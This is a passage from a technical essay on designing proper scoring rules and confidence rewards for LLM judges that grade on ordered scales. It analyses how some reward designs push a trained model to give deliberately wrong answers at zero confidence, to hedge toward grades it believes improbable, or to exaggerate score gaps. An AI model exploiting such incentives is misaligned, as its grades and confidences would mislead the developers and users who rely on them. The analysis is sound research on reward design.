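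When a judge puts all its probability on one grade, the RPS is the distance between that grade and the label. If the judge is certain of a 2 and the label is 4, its cumulative probabilities are wrong at the boundaries after 2 and after 3, and each error adds 1. A judge that can only express certainty therefore does best by naming its median, just as it would under a linear penalty. Gneiting and Raftery note that the continuous version of the score likewise generalizes absolute error. The Brier score penalizes such a judge by 2 for any wrong grade, so the judge does best by naming its mode. The choice between these two scores therefore still affects which grade a judge learns to give, even if it claims certainty however it is trained.

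The proof also works if the developer gives the boundaries different positive weights, because the expected penalty for each question is still lowest when the judge reports honestly. The clinic that cares most about the boundary between 1 and 2 could weight it four times as heavily as the rest without giving the judge any reason to misreport its probabilities.

### The dispute over distance

A judge that learned to report its belief exactly would give the same distribution under all three scores. But real judges' reports are imperfect, and the scores rank imperfect reports differently. Suppose the label is 3 on a five-grade scale, and two judges each give it a probability of 0.5. The first spreads the rest over the neighbouring grades and reports (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). The second puts the rest at the ends of the scale and reports (0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25). Both judges get a Brier score of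 0.375 and a logarithmic score of 1, but the RPS is 0.125 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

Epstein proposed the RPS in 1969 for forecasts of ordered categories. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting*, Constantinou and Fenton (2012) argued that football forecasters should adopt it. The outcomes of a match are ordered because a draw lies between a home win and an away win. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one more goal to draw and two to win. Constantinou and Fenton found nine earlier studies that had scored such forecasts, none with a score that took this order into account.

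They then devised five test matches, each with a result, two competing forecasts and an argument about which forecast deserved the better score. In one, the home team wins and both forecasts had given this a 60% chance. One forecast put 30% on a draw and 10% on an away win, and the other did the reverse. Constantinou and Fenton say the first should score better because it points more clearly to a home win. Of the scores they compared, only the RPS ranked all five pairs as they wanted. (They divide it by the number of boundaries, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

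Their most controversial match also ends in a home win. The forecast they favour gave the home win a 50% chance and the draw 45%, while the other forecast gave them 55% and 10%. The first forecast gets the better RPS even though it gave the home win a lower probability. They defend this with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the away team will not win. The first forecast gives that bet a 95% chance of winning, and the second gives it 65%.

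Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects this method of argument because one result cannot show which forecast was better. If the home team truly had a 90% chance, a forecast of 90% was the best possible, even if the home team won and a rival had said 100%. Wheatcroft also finds an awkward case in a version of the controversial match with forecasts of (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If a home win were certain, the first forecast would have the better RPS despite giving the home win less probability, because it gains from the probability it puts on a draw that cannot happen. Moving three percentage points from the draw to the away win in the first forecast would reverse the ranking. For the gambler, Wheatcroft says that anyone who needs a yes-or-no forecast should score that forecast separately.

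On this view, a score should depend only on the probability the judge gave to the observed label. The logarithmic score is the only proper score that does so. With base-2 logarithms, if one judge's average penalty is 1 lower than another's, the first judge gave the observed labels twice as much probability on (geometric) average.

Wheatcroft tested the scores by simulation. In the first experiment, one forecaster always stated the true probabilities and the other always stated the alternative from the same test match. Wheatcroft measured how often each score put the true forecaster ahead after a given number of matches. The logarithmic score generally did best. When the two forecasts differed only in how they divided probability between a draw and an away win, the RPS was clearly the worst. The second experiment took realistic probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. When the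 wrong forecasts were very close to the true ones, the logarithmic score identified the true forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With larger errors, the logarithmic score usually still did best, but the other two did not differ significantly.

These results are less damaging to the RPS than they look. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and statisticians have known since the 1930s that no test separates two fully specified candidates more reliably than a test based on that ratio. The logarithmic score was therefore bound to do well when one candidate was exactly right. A developer who compares two trained judges must choose between imperfect forecasters, a problem Wheatcroft leaves mostly to future work.

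The gambler example also supports the RPS more than Wheatcroft allows. The RPS scores a separate yes-or-no forecast at each boundary between grades and adds the results. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score for such a forecast gives equal weight to users with every possible ratio of losses from the two kinds of error. For grades, the RPS is therefore twice the average penalty of users who each take their own α-quantile from the judge's report, with α spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal weight on each boundary. Distance matters to users who act on thresholds, such as "withhold anything below a 3", because an error of three grades crosses three thresholds, but it may not matter at all to users who need to know the exact grade.

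The RPS has a drawback even for the first group, because it penalizes confusion between neighbouring grades only lightly. If a judge shifts 10 percentage points of probability from grade 1 to grade 2, its expected Brier penalty rises by 0.02 and its expected RPS by 0.01. If it shifts them from grade 1 to grade 4, the Brier penalty also rises by 0.02, but the RPS rises by 0.03. A clinic that needs to separate 1s from 2s would do better to put extra weight on that boundary or use one of the other scores.

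The RPS formula printed in Wheatcroft's paper squares the differences for single outcomes before accumulating them, so code that follows it computes a different score from the RPS. This is probably a misprint, because the rankings that Wheatcroft reports for the controversial match agree with the correct formula.

### How harshly to punish overconfidence

The logarithmic score's penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. The honest report on the doubtful dose gives grade 5 a probability of zero, so the judge would receive an infinite penalty if a single careless annotator gave the answer a 5. A developer can cap the penalty, but the score is then no longer proper for every belief. The Brier score is at most 2, and the RPS on five grades is at most 4.

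Scoring rules also differ in how they penalise smaller errors. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that the logarithmic score favours forecasts that err towards more uncertainty. The *spherical* score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, favours forecasts that err towards less uncertainty. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an answer is safe. Saying 90% raises its expected logarithmic penalty by 0.064 bits, while saying 70% raises it by only 0.037 bits. The Brier score penalises the two errors equally. A developer whose users suffer more from overconfidence than from vagueness therefore has a reason, unrelated to the distance between grades, to choose the logarithmic score.

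### How a language model can state a distribution

A judge can write its probabilities as text after its reasoning, for example "1: 45%, 2: 30%, 3: 20%, 4: 5%, 5: 0%". This works with any model and lets the reasoning inform the numbers. But it takes extra tokens, the numbers may not add up to 100%, and the model may favour round figures that only loosely reflect its reasoning.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write several answers to a question, each with a confidence. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model ranks tuberculosis first, pneumonia second and bronchitis third, but then assigns them confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which no longer show that it ranked pneumonia above bronchitis.

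Their reward counts the correct answers in the list and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences, so each answer gets its own Brier term. On medical cases where several diagnoses can be correct, the model listed three diagnoses and got 0.77 right per case on average, using 510 tokens. A model trained to give one diagnosis with a confidence got 0.65 right over three samples, using 1,378 tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On questions with some of the supporting text removed, the list again used fewer tokens and covered more correct answers, and its first answer was slightly more accurate, at 19% against 17%. The main answer can therefore lose accuracy, but it does not always.

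This format suits open questions with too many possible answers to list, but on a five-point scale the judge can list all five grades. Exactly one of them is correct, so the first part of the reward is then always 1 and the second is the ordinary Brier score divided by five. If the judge lists only three grades, it does best by naming the three most probable. For the untraceable study, these are 1, 4 and 5, which leaves 20% of the probability unassigned. The developer would have to decide how to divide that 20% between grades 2 and 3 before computing an RPS.

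Sampling a single-grade judge many times and counting its grades is not a good substitute for having it report a distribution, because the counts don't measure how probable the judge thinks each grade is. After training with an exact-match reward, 100 samples on the doubtful dose might all be 1s, although the judge's evidence supports a 1 with only 45% probability.

The developer can instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "1" to "5" where it would write the grade. This requires no extra text, and the probabilities always form a complete distribution after rescaling. However, some providers do not offer access to them. Also, if the judge reasons first and its reasoning ends with "so this deserves a 2", the token probabilities would put nearly all the weight on 2, even if the judge would have reached a different grade on another attempt.

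The training determines what token probabilities mean. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that produces a distribution over ordered ratings in this way, but learns mainly from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training the model to rate the preferred answer higher pushes that answer's distribution towards the top of the scale and the other's towards the bottom, even if both answers are mediocre. When people disagree, different distributions can fit their preferences equally well. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the model could rate A as a 5 with 70% probability and a 1 otherwise, and B as a 3 with certainty. It could also rate A as a 3 with certainty, and B as a 1 with 70% probability and a 5 otherwise. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" keep the ratings in the right part of the scale, but training still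 pushes them to the edges of that part. The width of such a distribution therefore doesn't honestly report how uncertain the model is about a reference label.

A developer with reference grades can train the token probabilities directly on a proper score. The average logarithmic score over the training items is *cross-entropy*, the standard objective for training language models. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) compares cross-entropy with objectives that add other proper scores, including the RPS for ordered scales. Its models are small text encoders that answer questions about biomedical texts, such as what rating a patient gave a drug in a review. They output a probability for every option in one pass, so they take little compute to run but produce no written reasoning.

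Deka then adjusted each model's probabilities with fitted *temperatures*, numbers that make a distribution more or less extreme. After this step, no objective gave clearly better calibration than cross-entropy, so a developer should try this simple adjustment before crediting a reward with better probabilities. But Deka's main calibration measure uses only the confidence in the top option, so it cannot show whether the RPS moved the remaining probability closer to the label.

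### How people report under proper scores

A proper score guarantees honesty only from someone who maximizes expected reward. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people do so when they already know the right answer, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 20%. They then asked for the probability that the urn was red, so an honest student only had to repeat the number.

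The payment followed the *binarized scoring rule*, which converts the squared error into a chance of winning a prize. A student who reported a probability q that the urn was red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Because the prize is fixed, reporting honestly is the best strategy even for someone who dislikes risk. All the students read that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning.

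When the screen also showed the chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when it did not. The difference came from cases where the true probability was not 50%, in which the share of false reports rose from 20.3% to 52.8%. Most of the extra false reports lay between the true probability and 50%.

The incentives may explain why. If the true chance of red is 80%, a student who says 70% lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Students may think this protection is worth losing one percentage point. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report cut false reports to 32.5% and removed the pull towards the centre. Students who saw the numbers only as feedback after each round started out as honest as the uninformed group, but their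 false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

Danz and colleagues also had 162 people choose directly from the pairs of chances behind the rule, without asking about their beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. Showing people the numbers also increased false reports under the quadratic rule, which pays money according to the Brier score, from 25.6% to 39.2%. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, had confirmed an earlier comparison that favored the binarized rule over the quadratic one, but that does not show that people report honestly under the binarized rule.

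The evidence for this effect still comes mainly from one team's experiments. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre by reanalysing the original data. This checks the calculations but doesn't test whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with a planned sample of 140 conference participants, but only 8 took part and the registration lists no results.

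*Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with five ordered categories, which comes closer to a grading task. In it, 379 people bid in an auction against a machine that was equally likely to make any bid in a known range. They then divided 100 points among five equal parts of the range to show where they thought the machine's bid would fall. The right answer was 20 points for each part, and the participants had passed a test on uniform probabilities, but more than 72% gave another answer, usually with a peak in the middle. In the main version of the experiment, the average answer was about 12, 22, 30, 24 and 12 points.

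Danz and colleagues' students moved towards 50% and so claimed too little certainty, while Crosetto and colleagues' participants moved towards the middle of the range and so claimed too much. The two biases probably also have different causes. Crosetto and colleagues did not show participants the payment formula and told them that honesty would pay best, so participants could not have hedged in response to the payoff numbers. Those who expected different bids from the machine also bid differently themselves, which suggests that many really did believe in the peak, and no scoring rule can correct a sincere but mistaken belief.

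### What carries over to a trained judge

The hedging that Danz and colleagues observed gives no direct reason to expect hedging from a judge trained by gradient descent, because such a judge does not look at a table of payoffs and decide to hedge.

The incentive is weak here too. Suppose that a judge grading items like the doubtful dose sometimes gives the honest report and sometimes moves 10 percentage points from grade 1 to grade 2. When the label is 1, the false report's RPS is worse by 0.12. When the label is anything else, which happens 55% of the time, it is better by 0.08. The honest report is better by only 0.01 on average, so training needs many similar items to reliably favor it. If the model initially tends to state cautious or round numbers, a small distortion could survive because correcting it improves the reward so little.

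People's biases can also enter through the labels. If annotators state probabilities for the grades and favour the middle of the scale, as Crosetto and colleagues' participants did, a proper score will train the judge to reproduce that bias. If several annotators each give one grade instead, the observed frequencies can serve as the label, and no one has to state a probability.

A judge that reads its reward formula in the prompt is more like the students. It can reason about the payoffs before it answers, which could lead it to choose a report that seems safe over its honest one. It might also calculate the expected reward correctly and find that an honest report maximizes it, as the calculator helped some students do. The experiments tested only people, so either outcome is a conjecture. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to ask for honest probabilities in the prompt and leave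 out the payoff table.

Developers can run Danz and colleagues' comparison on their own judge. They would give it prompts that state the chance of each label, once with the reward formula and once with only the instruction to report truthfully. The right answer is the same in both cases, so any difference between the two sets of reports would come from the formula.

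## Rewards for a score with a stated confidence

A judge can also give one grade and a single number for how likely that grade is to be right, such as "1, 45%" for the answer with the doubtful dose. This takes less text than a probability for every grade, and a clinic can use the confidence to decide which grades to check by hand. But it doesn't show how likely each of the other grades is, so "1, 45%" could mean that the most likely alternative is a 2 or a 5. The judge also chooses the grade and the confidence together, so a reward for one can change the best choice of the other.

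### Correctness minus a squared error

Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward of this kind, using a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.

If P is the probability that the answer is right, the expected squared error is (q − P)² + P(1 − P), as it was for each yes-or-no question in the ranked probability score. Subtracting this from P gives the expected reward:

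P² − (q − P)².

The second term is zero only if q equals P, so an honest confidence is best whatever the answer. That leaves only the first term, which is highest for the most probable answer. Damani and colleagues prove both results in one theorem. For the doubtful dose, "1, 45%" has an expected reward of 0.20, "2, 30%" has 0.09, and "1, 95%" has −0.05.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates the RLCR reward to how users act on a stated confidence. Suppose a user relies on an answer only if its confidence is at least t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. Averaging the user's gain or loss over t from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the RLCR reward. The reward therefore suits a developer whose users require different levels of confidence before they act.

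Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidences and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. On the original questions, the average gap was 0.37 for the model trained only on correctness and 0.03 for the RLCR model, whose accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points lower. On mathematics problems, the gap was 0.26 for the model trained only on correctness and 0.10 for the RLCR model, with accuracies of 72.9% and 72.7%.

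The reward reduced the gap more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its gap only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had a gap of 0.09 even without that analysis. The improvement carried over only partly to six datasets unlike the training questions. The RLCR model's average gap there was 0.21, much smaller than the correctness-trained model's 0.46 but still large for a user who wants to take the stated confidence literally.

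### A harsher penalty can reward wrong answers

The theorem depends on the size of the penalty. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward with an honest confidence becomes P − 2P(1 − P), which is negative whenever P is between 0 and 0.5. In that range, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, has a higher expected reward, namely 0.

For the doubtful dose, "1, 45%" now has an expected reward of −0.045. The judge gets the highest expected reward by reporting "5, 0%", because it is certain that the label is not 5. The stated confidence matches the judge's belief, but a user who looks only at the score will see the highest one given to an answer that may be dangerous.

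A logarithmic penalty creates the same problem at any weight, because it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from five options and predicted the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With a logarithmic penalty, the model learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where the model still reached 59.5% accuracy. But when they trained a model on HotpotQA with the Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

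### Which combined rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general rule. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If both functions are smooth, the combined reward never favours a less probable answer or a false confidence as long as it meets three conditions:

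- q f′(q) + (1 − q) g′(q) = 0, so a judge whose confidence is honest gains nothing by shifting it slightly.
- As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition prevents deliberate errors. When the judge reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward rises with P at the rate f(P) − g(P). By the second condition, this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that it isn't negative there. For a Brier penalty with weight k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so the reward meets the last condition only if k is at most 1. The conditions guarantee only that honesty is never worse than the alternatives. Even a reward for correctness alone meets them, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If f strictly increases and g strictly decreases, honesty is the unique best response.

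Tan and colleagues then trained small models with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with some sources removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

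With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts deliberate errors only where the chance of being right is below 50%. A judge trained with such a reward could seem accurate on average while giving false grades to the items it is least sure about. Both unsafe rewards brought accuracy close to zero on one set of mathematics problems, but on another the double Brier penalty did not visibly reduce it.

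A safe reward can still lower a model's accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested a safe hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which cut accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss with the ordinary RLCR reward in models trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 22.3% accuracy with RLCR, compared with 43.1% when trained on correctness alone. Reducing the Brier weight to 1/3 raised accuracy to 44.5%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.31.

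The likely reason is that RLCR barely rewards attempts at hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for giving up. With a weight of 1/3 on the Brier penalty, the expected reward is 0.07. Xuan and colleagues propose a reward in which every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. When its two strength settings both equal β, this reward is the same, apart from scale, as one with a Brier penalty of weight β/(1 + β). If the settings differ, the reward violates the first of the three conditions, and reporting an honest confidence is no longer the best response.

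### Partial credit turns the confidence term into a hedge

Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, but the calculation for a five-grade judge is short. Suppose the judge earns a credit s for its grade under the half-credit reward. It also states a confidence q that predicts this credit, and its reward is s − (q − s)². If the credit has mean m and variance v under the judge's belief, the expected reward is

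m − v − (q − m)².

The best confidence to state is m, the expected credit for the grade. The judge then chooses the grade with the highest m − v, where v is the variance of that credit. With exact-match credit, m is P, the probability that the grade is correct, and v is P(1 − P), so m − v is P² and the variance never changes which grade is best. With half credit, two grades can have similar expected credit but very different variances, so the variance can change which grade is best.

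Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller that may react dangerously with another drug the patient takes, and the judge assigns probabilities (0.55, 0.15, 0.30, 0, 0) to grades 1 to 5. Grade 1 is both the mode and the median. With half credit alone, the judge would report grade 1, because its expected credit is 0.625, compared with 0.575 for grade 2. But a report of 1 usually earns either 1 or 0, so its variance is 0.197. A report of 2 earns 0.5 unless the label is 2, so its variance is only 0.032. Subtracting the variance from the expected credit leaves 0.428 for grade 1 and 0.543 for grade 2, so the judge would report grade 2 instead.

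The confidence term therefore creates a hedge that neither half credit nor RLCR would produce alone. The stated confidence makes the hedge worse, because the judge reports "2, 57.5%", which most users would take to mean that the label is probably 2, although the judge gives that only a 15% chance.

As shown earlier, half credit alone makes the most probable grade the best report whenever its probability is above 0.5. Adding the confidence term removes that guarantee. If the judge gives probability P to a label of 1 and 1 − P to a label of 3, reporting 2 always earns 0.5, with no variance, while reporting 1 has an expected reward of P². The judge therefore does best by reporting 2, a grade to which it has given zero probability, unless it is more than about 71% sure of either 1 or 3.

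The problem remains if the confidence predicts an exact match while the grade still earns half credit. The expected reward is then m − P(1 − P), which is 0.378 for grade 1 and 0.448 for grade 2, so the judge reports "2, 15%". The 15% is an honest confidence in grade 2, but the grade is still a hedge.

### Ways to remove the hedge

Giving the squared error a smaller weight λ makes the expected rewards 0.625 − 0.197λ for grade 1 and 0.575 − 0.032λ for grade 2. Grade 1 earns more only when λ is below 0.05/0.165, or about 0.30, so the weight of 1/3 that helped Xuan and colleagues' model would be slightly too high for this belief. No positive weight is low enough for every belief. When the judge is sure that the label is 1 or 3, the confidence it needs to report a 1 falls from 71% to 58% with a weight of 1/3, and to 52% with a weight of 0.1.

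If the directive is to report the mode, the simplest fix is to use exact match for both the grade and the confidence. This is the original RLCR reward, and under it the judge reports "1, 55%". This reward doesn't distinguish near misses from distant ones, but a developer who wants the mode doesn't need it to.

A developer who does want credit for distance can change the formula. The reward above equals

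(2qs − q²) + (s − s²).

The second part is zero when s is 0 or 1, so it doesn't affect right-or-wrong answers. When s is 0.5, it is 0.25, so the usual formula adds a hidden bonus for every near miss. Without the second part, the expected reward is m² − (q − m)², and the judge reports the grade with the highest expected credit and an honest estimate of that credit.

| Reward | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|
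| Half credit alone | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Half credit minus squared error | 0.428 | 0.543 |
| The same with weight 1/3 | 0.559 | 0.564 |
| Exact match minus squared error (RLCR) | 0.303 | 0.023 |
| Half credit without the hidden bonus | 0.391 | 0.331 |

This repair is an instance of a known result. In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, Frongillo and Kash (2015) study how many numbers a forecaster must report for a score to elicit a given quantity. For example, no score elicits a variance by itself, but a score can elicit it through two reported numbers. *Isotonic regression for functionals of elicitation complexity greater than one* (2021) gives a general formula for eliciting a best action together with its expected loss, and 2qs − q² fits that formula.

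The repair doesn't change which grade is best under the credit alone, so half credit still leads to a 2 for the doubtful dose. It is more useful with a consistent reward. If the credit is 1 − d/4, where d is the distance from the label, the judge should report its median. For the painkiller, that is a 1 with an expected credit of 0.8125, which users can read as an expected error of 0.75 grades. The usual squared-error formula would favor a 2 even with this credit, since grade 2 has an expected reward of 0.780 and grade 1 only 0.763. Under the repair, a judge with low confidence gains little from a better grade, because each unit of credit adds only 2q to the reward. Adding s to the reward fixes this without changing the best response.

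Developers can also separate the two rewards during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the updates for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Its method assigns one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the confidence tokens. A judge trained this way would receive only the half credit for its grade, so the variance would not affect which grade it chose. Damani and colleagues tried a related method on a model already trained for correctness, training only its uncertainty analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than RLCR's did.

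*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the probabilities of a pair of tokens and trains it directly by regression. This avoids using written confidences, which tend to collapse to a few values. But the method also uses the gap between confidence and outcome to weight the training of the answers, so it doesn't fully separate training the confidence from training the answers.

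Reporting a full distribution avoids the conflict without any of these adjustments. The judge reports (0.55, 0.15, 0.30, 0, 0) under a strictly proper score, and the developer calculates the grade afterwards, so the judge cannot reduce the variance of its reward by choosing a different grade. On a five-point scale, the distribution takes only a few more numbers than a single confidence, and here it shows users that the main alternative to a 1 is a 3. A grade with a single confidence makes more sense when the scale has many grades or when users need only a threshold for manual review.

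### A bonus for a wide gap is not a confidence reward

Chen and colleagues include a term called "confidence" in the reward for a judge that scores pairs of answers. The judge earns an extra 0.2 if it ranks the answers correctly and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the gap between the reference scores. They don't prompt the judge for a probability, so the reward has to use the size of the gap instead.

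Once the judge has chosen an order, widening the gap can never lower its chance of earning this bonus. If the true gap is 1, the judge earns the bonus whether it reports a gap of 1 or 9. Only the term for accurate scores limits this exaggeration, and only loosely, since it gives 1.0 for exact scores and still gives 0.6 when the errors total at most 2.

Suppose the judge assigns probability 1 to a reference score of 5 for the second answer. For the first answer, it assigns probability 0.40 to a score of 6, 0.35 to 7 and 0.25 to 8. The first answer scores higher in every case, so the table leaves out the reward for getting the order right.

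| Scores reported | Reward for accuracy | Gap bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 7 and 5 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 8 and 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Without the bonus, the judge would report 6, the most probable score, but the bonus makes 8 its best report, even though 8 is the least probable of the three. The median is 7 and the mean is 6.85, so reporting 8 is dishonest whether the judge was told to report its most probable score, its median or its mean.

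The gap also doesn't reliably show how certain the judge is. A judge that knew the scores were 6 and 5 would report exactly those, a gap of 1, because any other report would lose 0.4 for accuracy and gain nothing. The unsure judge reports a gap of 3, so in this case the wider gap comes from the less certain judge.

The bonus also breaks the first of Tan and colleagues' conditions if the gap between scores counts as a confidence. A wider gap can increase the reward when the order is right, but when the order is wrong the judge loses 1.5 points whether its scores differ by 1 or by 9. Since the reward doesn't penalize overconfidence, it cannot elicit an honest confidence. Chen and colleagues removed the bonus only together with the accuracy term, so their experiments don't show how much exaggeration the bonus caused. A developer who wants to know how sure the judge is could ask it for the probability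 that its order is correct, and subtract the squared error of that probability from the reward for a correct order.

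## How reinforcement learning changes what a reward brings out

A trained judge may not learn to give the report its reward favours, or may give it in a way that hides the judge's uncertainty. Training on sampled grades removes the variation in a judge's answers that could have shown this uncertainty. Some training methods also rescale the rewards before using them, which can favour a different report.

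### Rewarding sampled grades removes the judge's doubt

If a judge samples grade a with probability π(a), its average reward is

Σ π(a) R(a), summed over all grades a,

where R(a) is the expected reward of that grade. This sum is linear in the sampling probabilities, so the judge never does better by mixing grades than by always giving the best one. Under the exact-match reward, for example, a judge that sampled grades in proportion to its belief about the doubtful dose would earn 0.335 on average, against 0.45 for always answering 1.

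Half credit and the penalties that are consistent for a median or a mean also lead the judge to give a single grade, and they differ only in which grade that is. So after enough training, neither repeated samples nor the probability of the token "1" shows the judge's belief.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the usual penalty has strength β, the best probability of sampling grade a is proportional to its starting probability times exp(R(a)/β). The table shows the result for a judge that starts by giving every grade equally often. *VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.04 to train a judge of image quality, though with a different reward.

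| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Exact match, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exact match, β = 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Half credit, β = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty preserves some spread, but no penalty strength β reproduces the belief. Matching the odds between grades 1 and 2 would take a β of about 0.37, while matching those between 2 and 3 would take about 0.25. The spread also depends on the judge's distribution before training. A judge that started at (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) would end at (0.55, 0.24, 0.18, 0.02, 0.01) with exact match and a β of 0.1. That resembles the belief only by coincidence, since a different starting distribution would have given a different result on the same evidence.

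### Averaging helps only while the judge's answers vary

Before this kind of training, the spread of a judge's scores can be useful. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, read the probabilities that four language models gave to each score from 1 to 9 and used either the most probable score or the mean to predict which of two responses people preferred. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time without reasoning first, using the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%.

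Much of the gain came from the 35% of those pairs in which Llama's most probable score was the same for both responses. In these ties, the mean score was higher for the preferred response 69% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about which response was better, although this doesn't show that they matched the frequencies of any set of labels.

Written reasoning narrowed the spread even without further training. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of Llama's distribution on the same benchmark fell from 0.101 without reasoning to 0.060 with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to one line of argument. A user could recover some of the lost variety by sampling several lines of argument, but a reward on the final grade trains all of them to reach the same grade.

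The judge that Wu and colleagues trained depends directly on this variety. It samples six scores for each image, and the reward compares each score with the mean score of another image, using the variances of both sets to measure uncertainty. Wu and colleagues report that the variability of the scores falls steadily during training.

Some of that fall in spread may reflect better evidence. But the reward gives the judge no reason to keep an honest spread, because all six scores for an image share the same variance and can earn different rewards only through their own values. A narrow spread after training is therefore poor evidence that the judge has become more certain.

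### A reward that stops at honest frequencies

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) used sampled answers to train a model to report honest probabilities. The model takes a question with a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. During training it samples 32 answers from these probabilities, and the reward for each answer is its correctness minus the probability the model gave it.

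On the doubtful dose, a judge trained this way might start by reporting grade 1 with probability 0.60. The label is 1 on 45% of such items, so reporting 1 earns an average reward of 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, and training makes that report less common. If the judge reports grade 2 with probability 0.20 and the label is 2 on 30% of such items, reporting 2 earns 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 on average and becomes more common. The probabilities stop changing when each grade's probability equals its share of the labels.

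Formally, let q(a) be the model's probability for answer a, and let o(a) be 1 if a is the label and 0 otherwise. The model samples a with probability q(a), so the average update, ignoring a constant factor that depends on the group size, is

Σ (o(a) − q(a)) ∇q(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (q(a) − o(a))²,

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The right side is a step that lowers half the Brier score, which is strictly proper.

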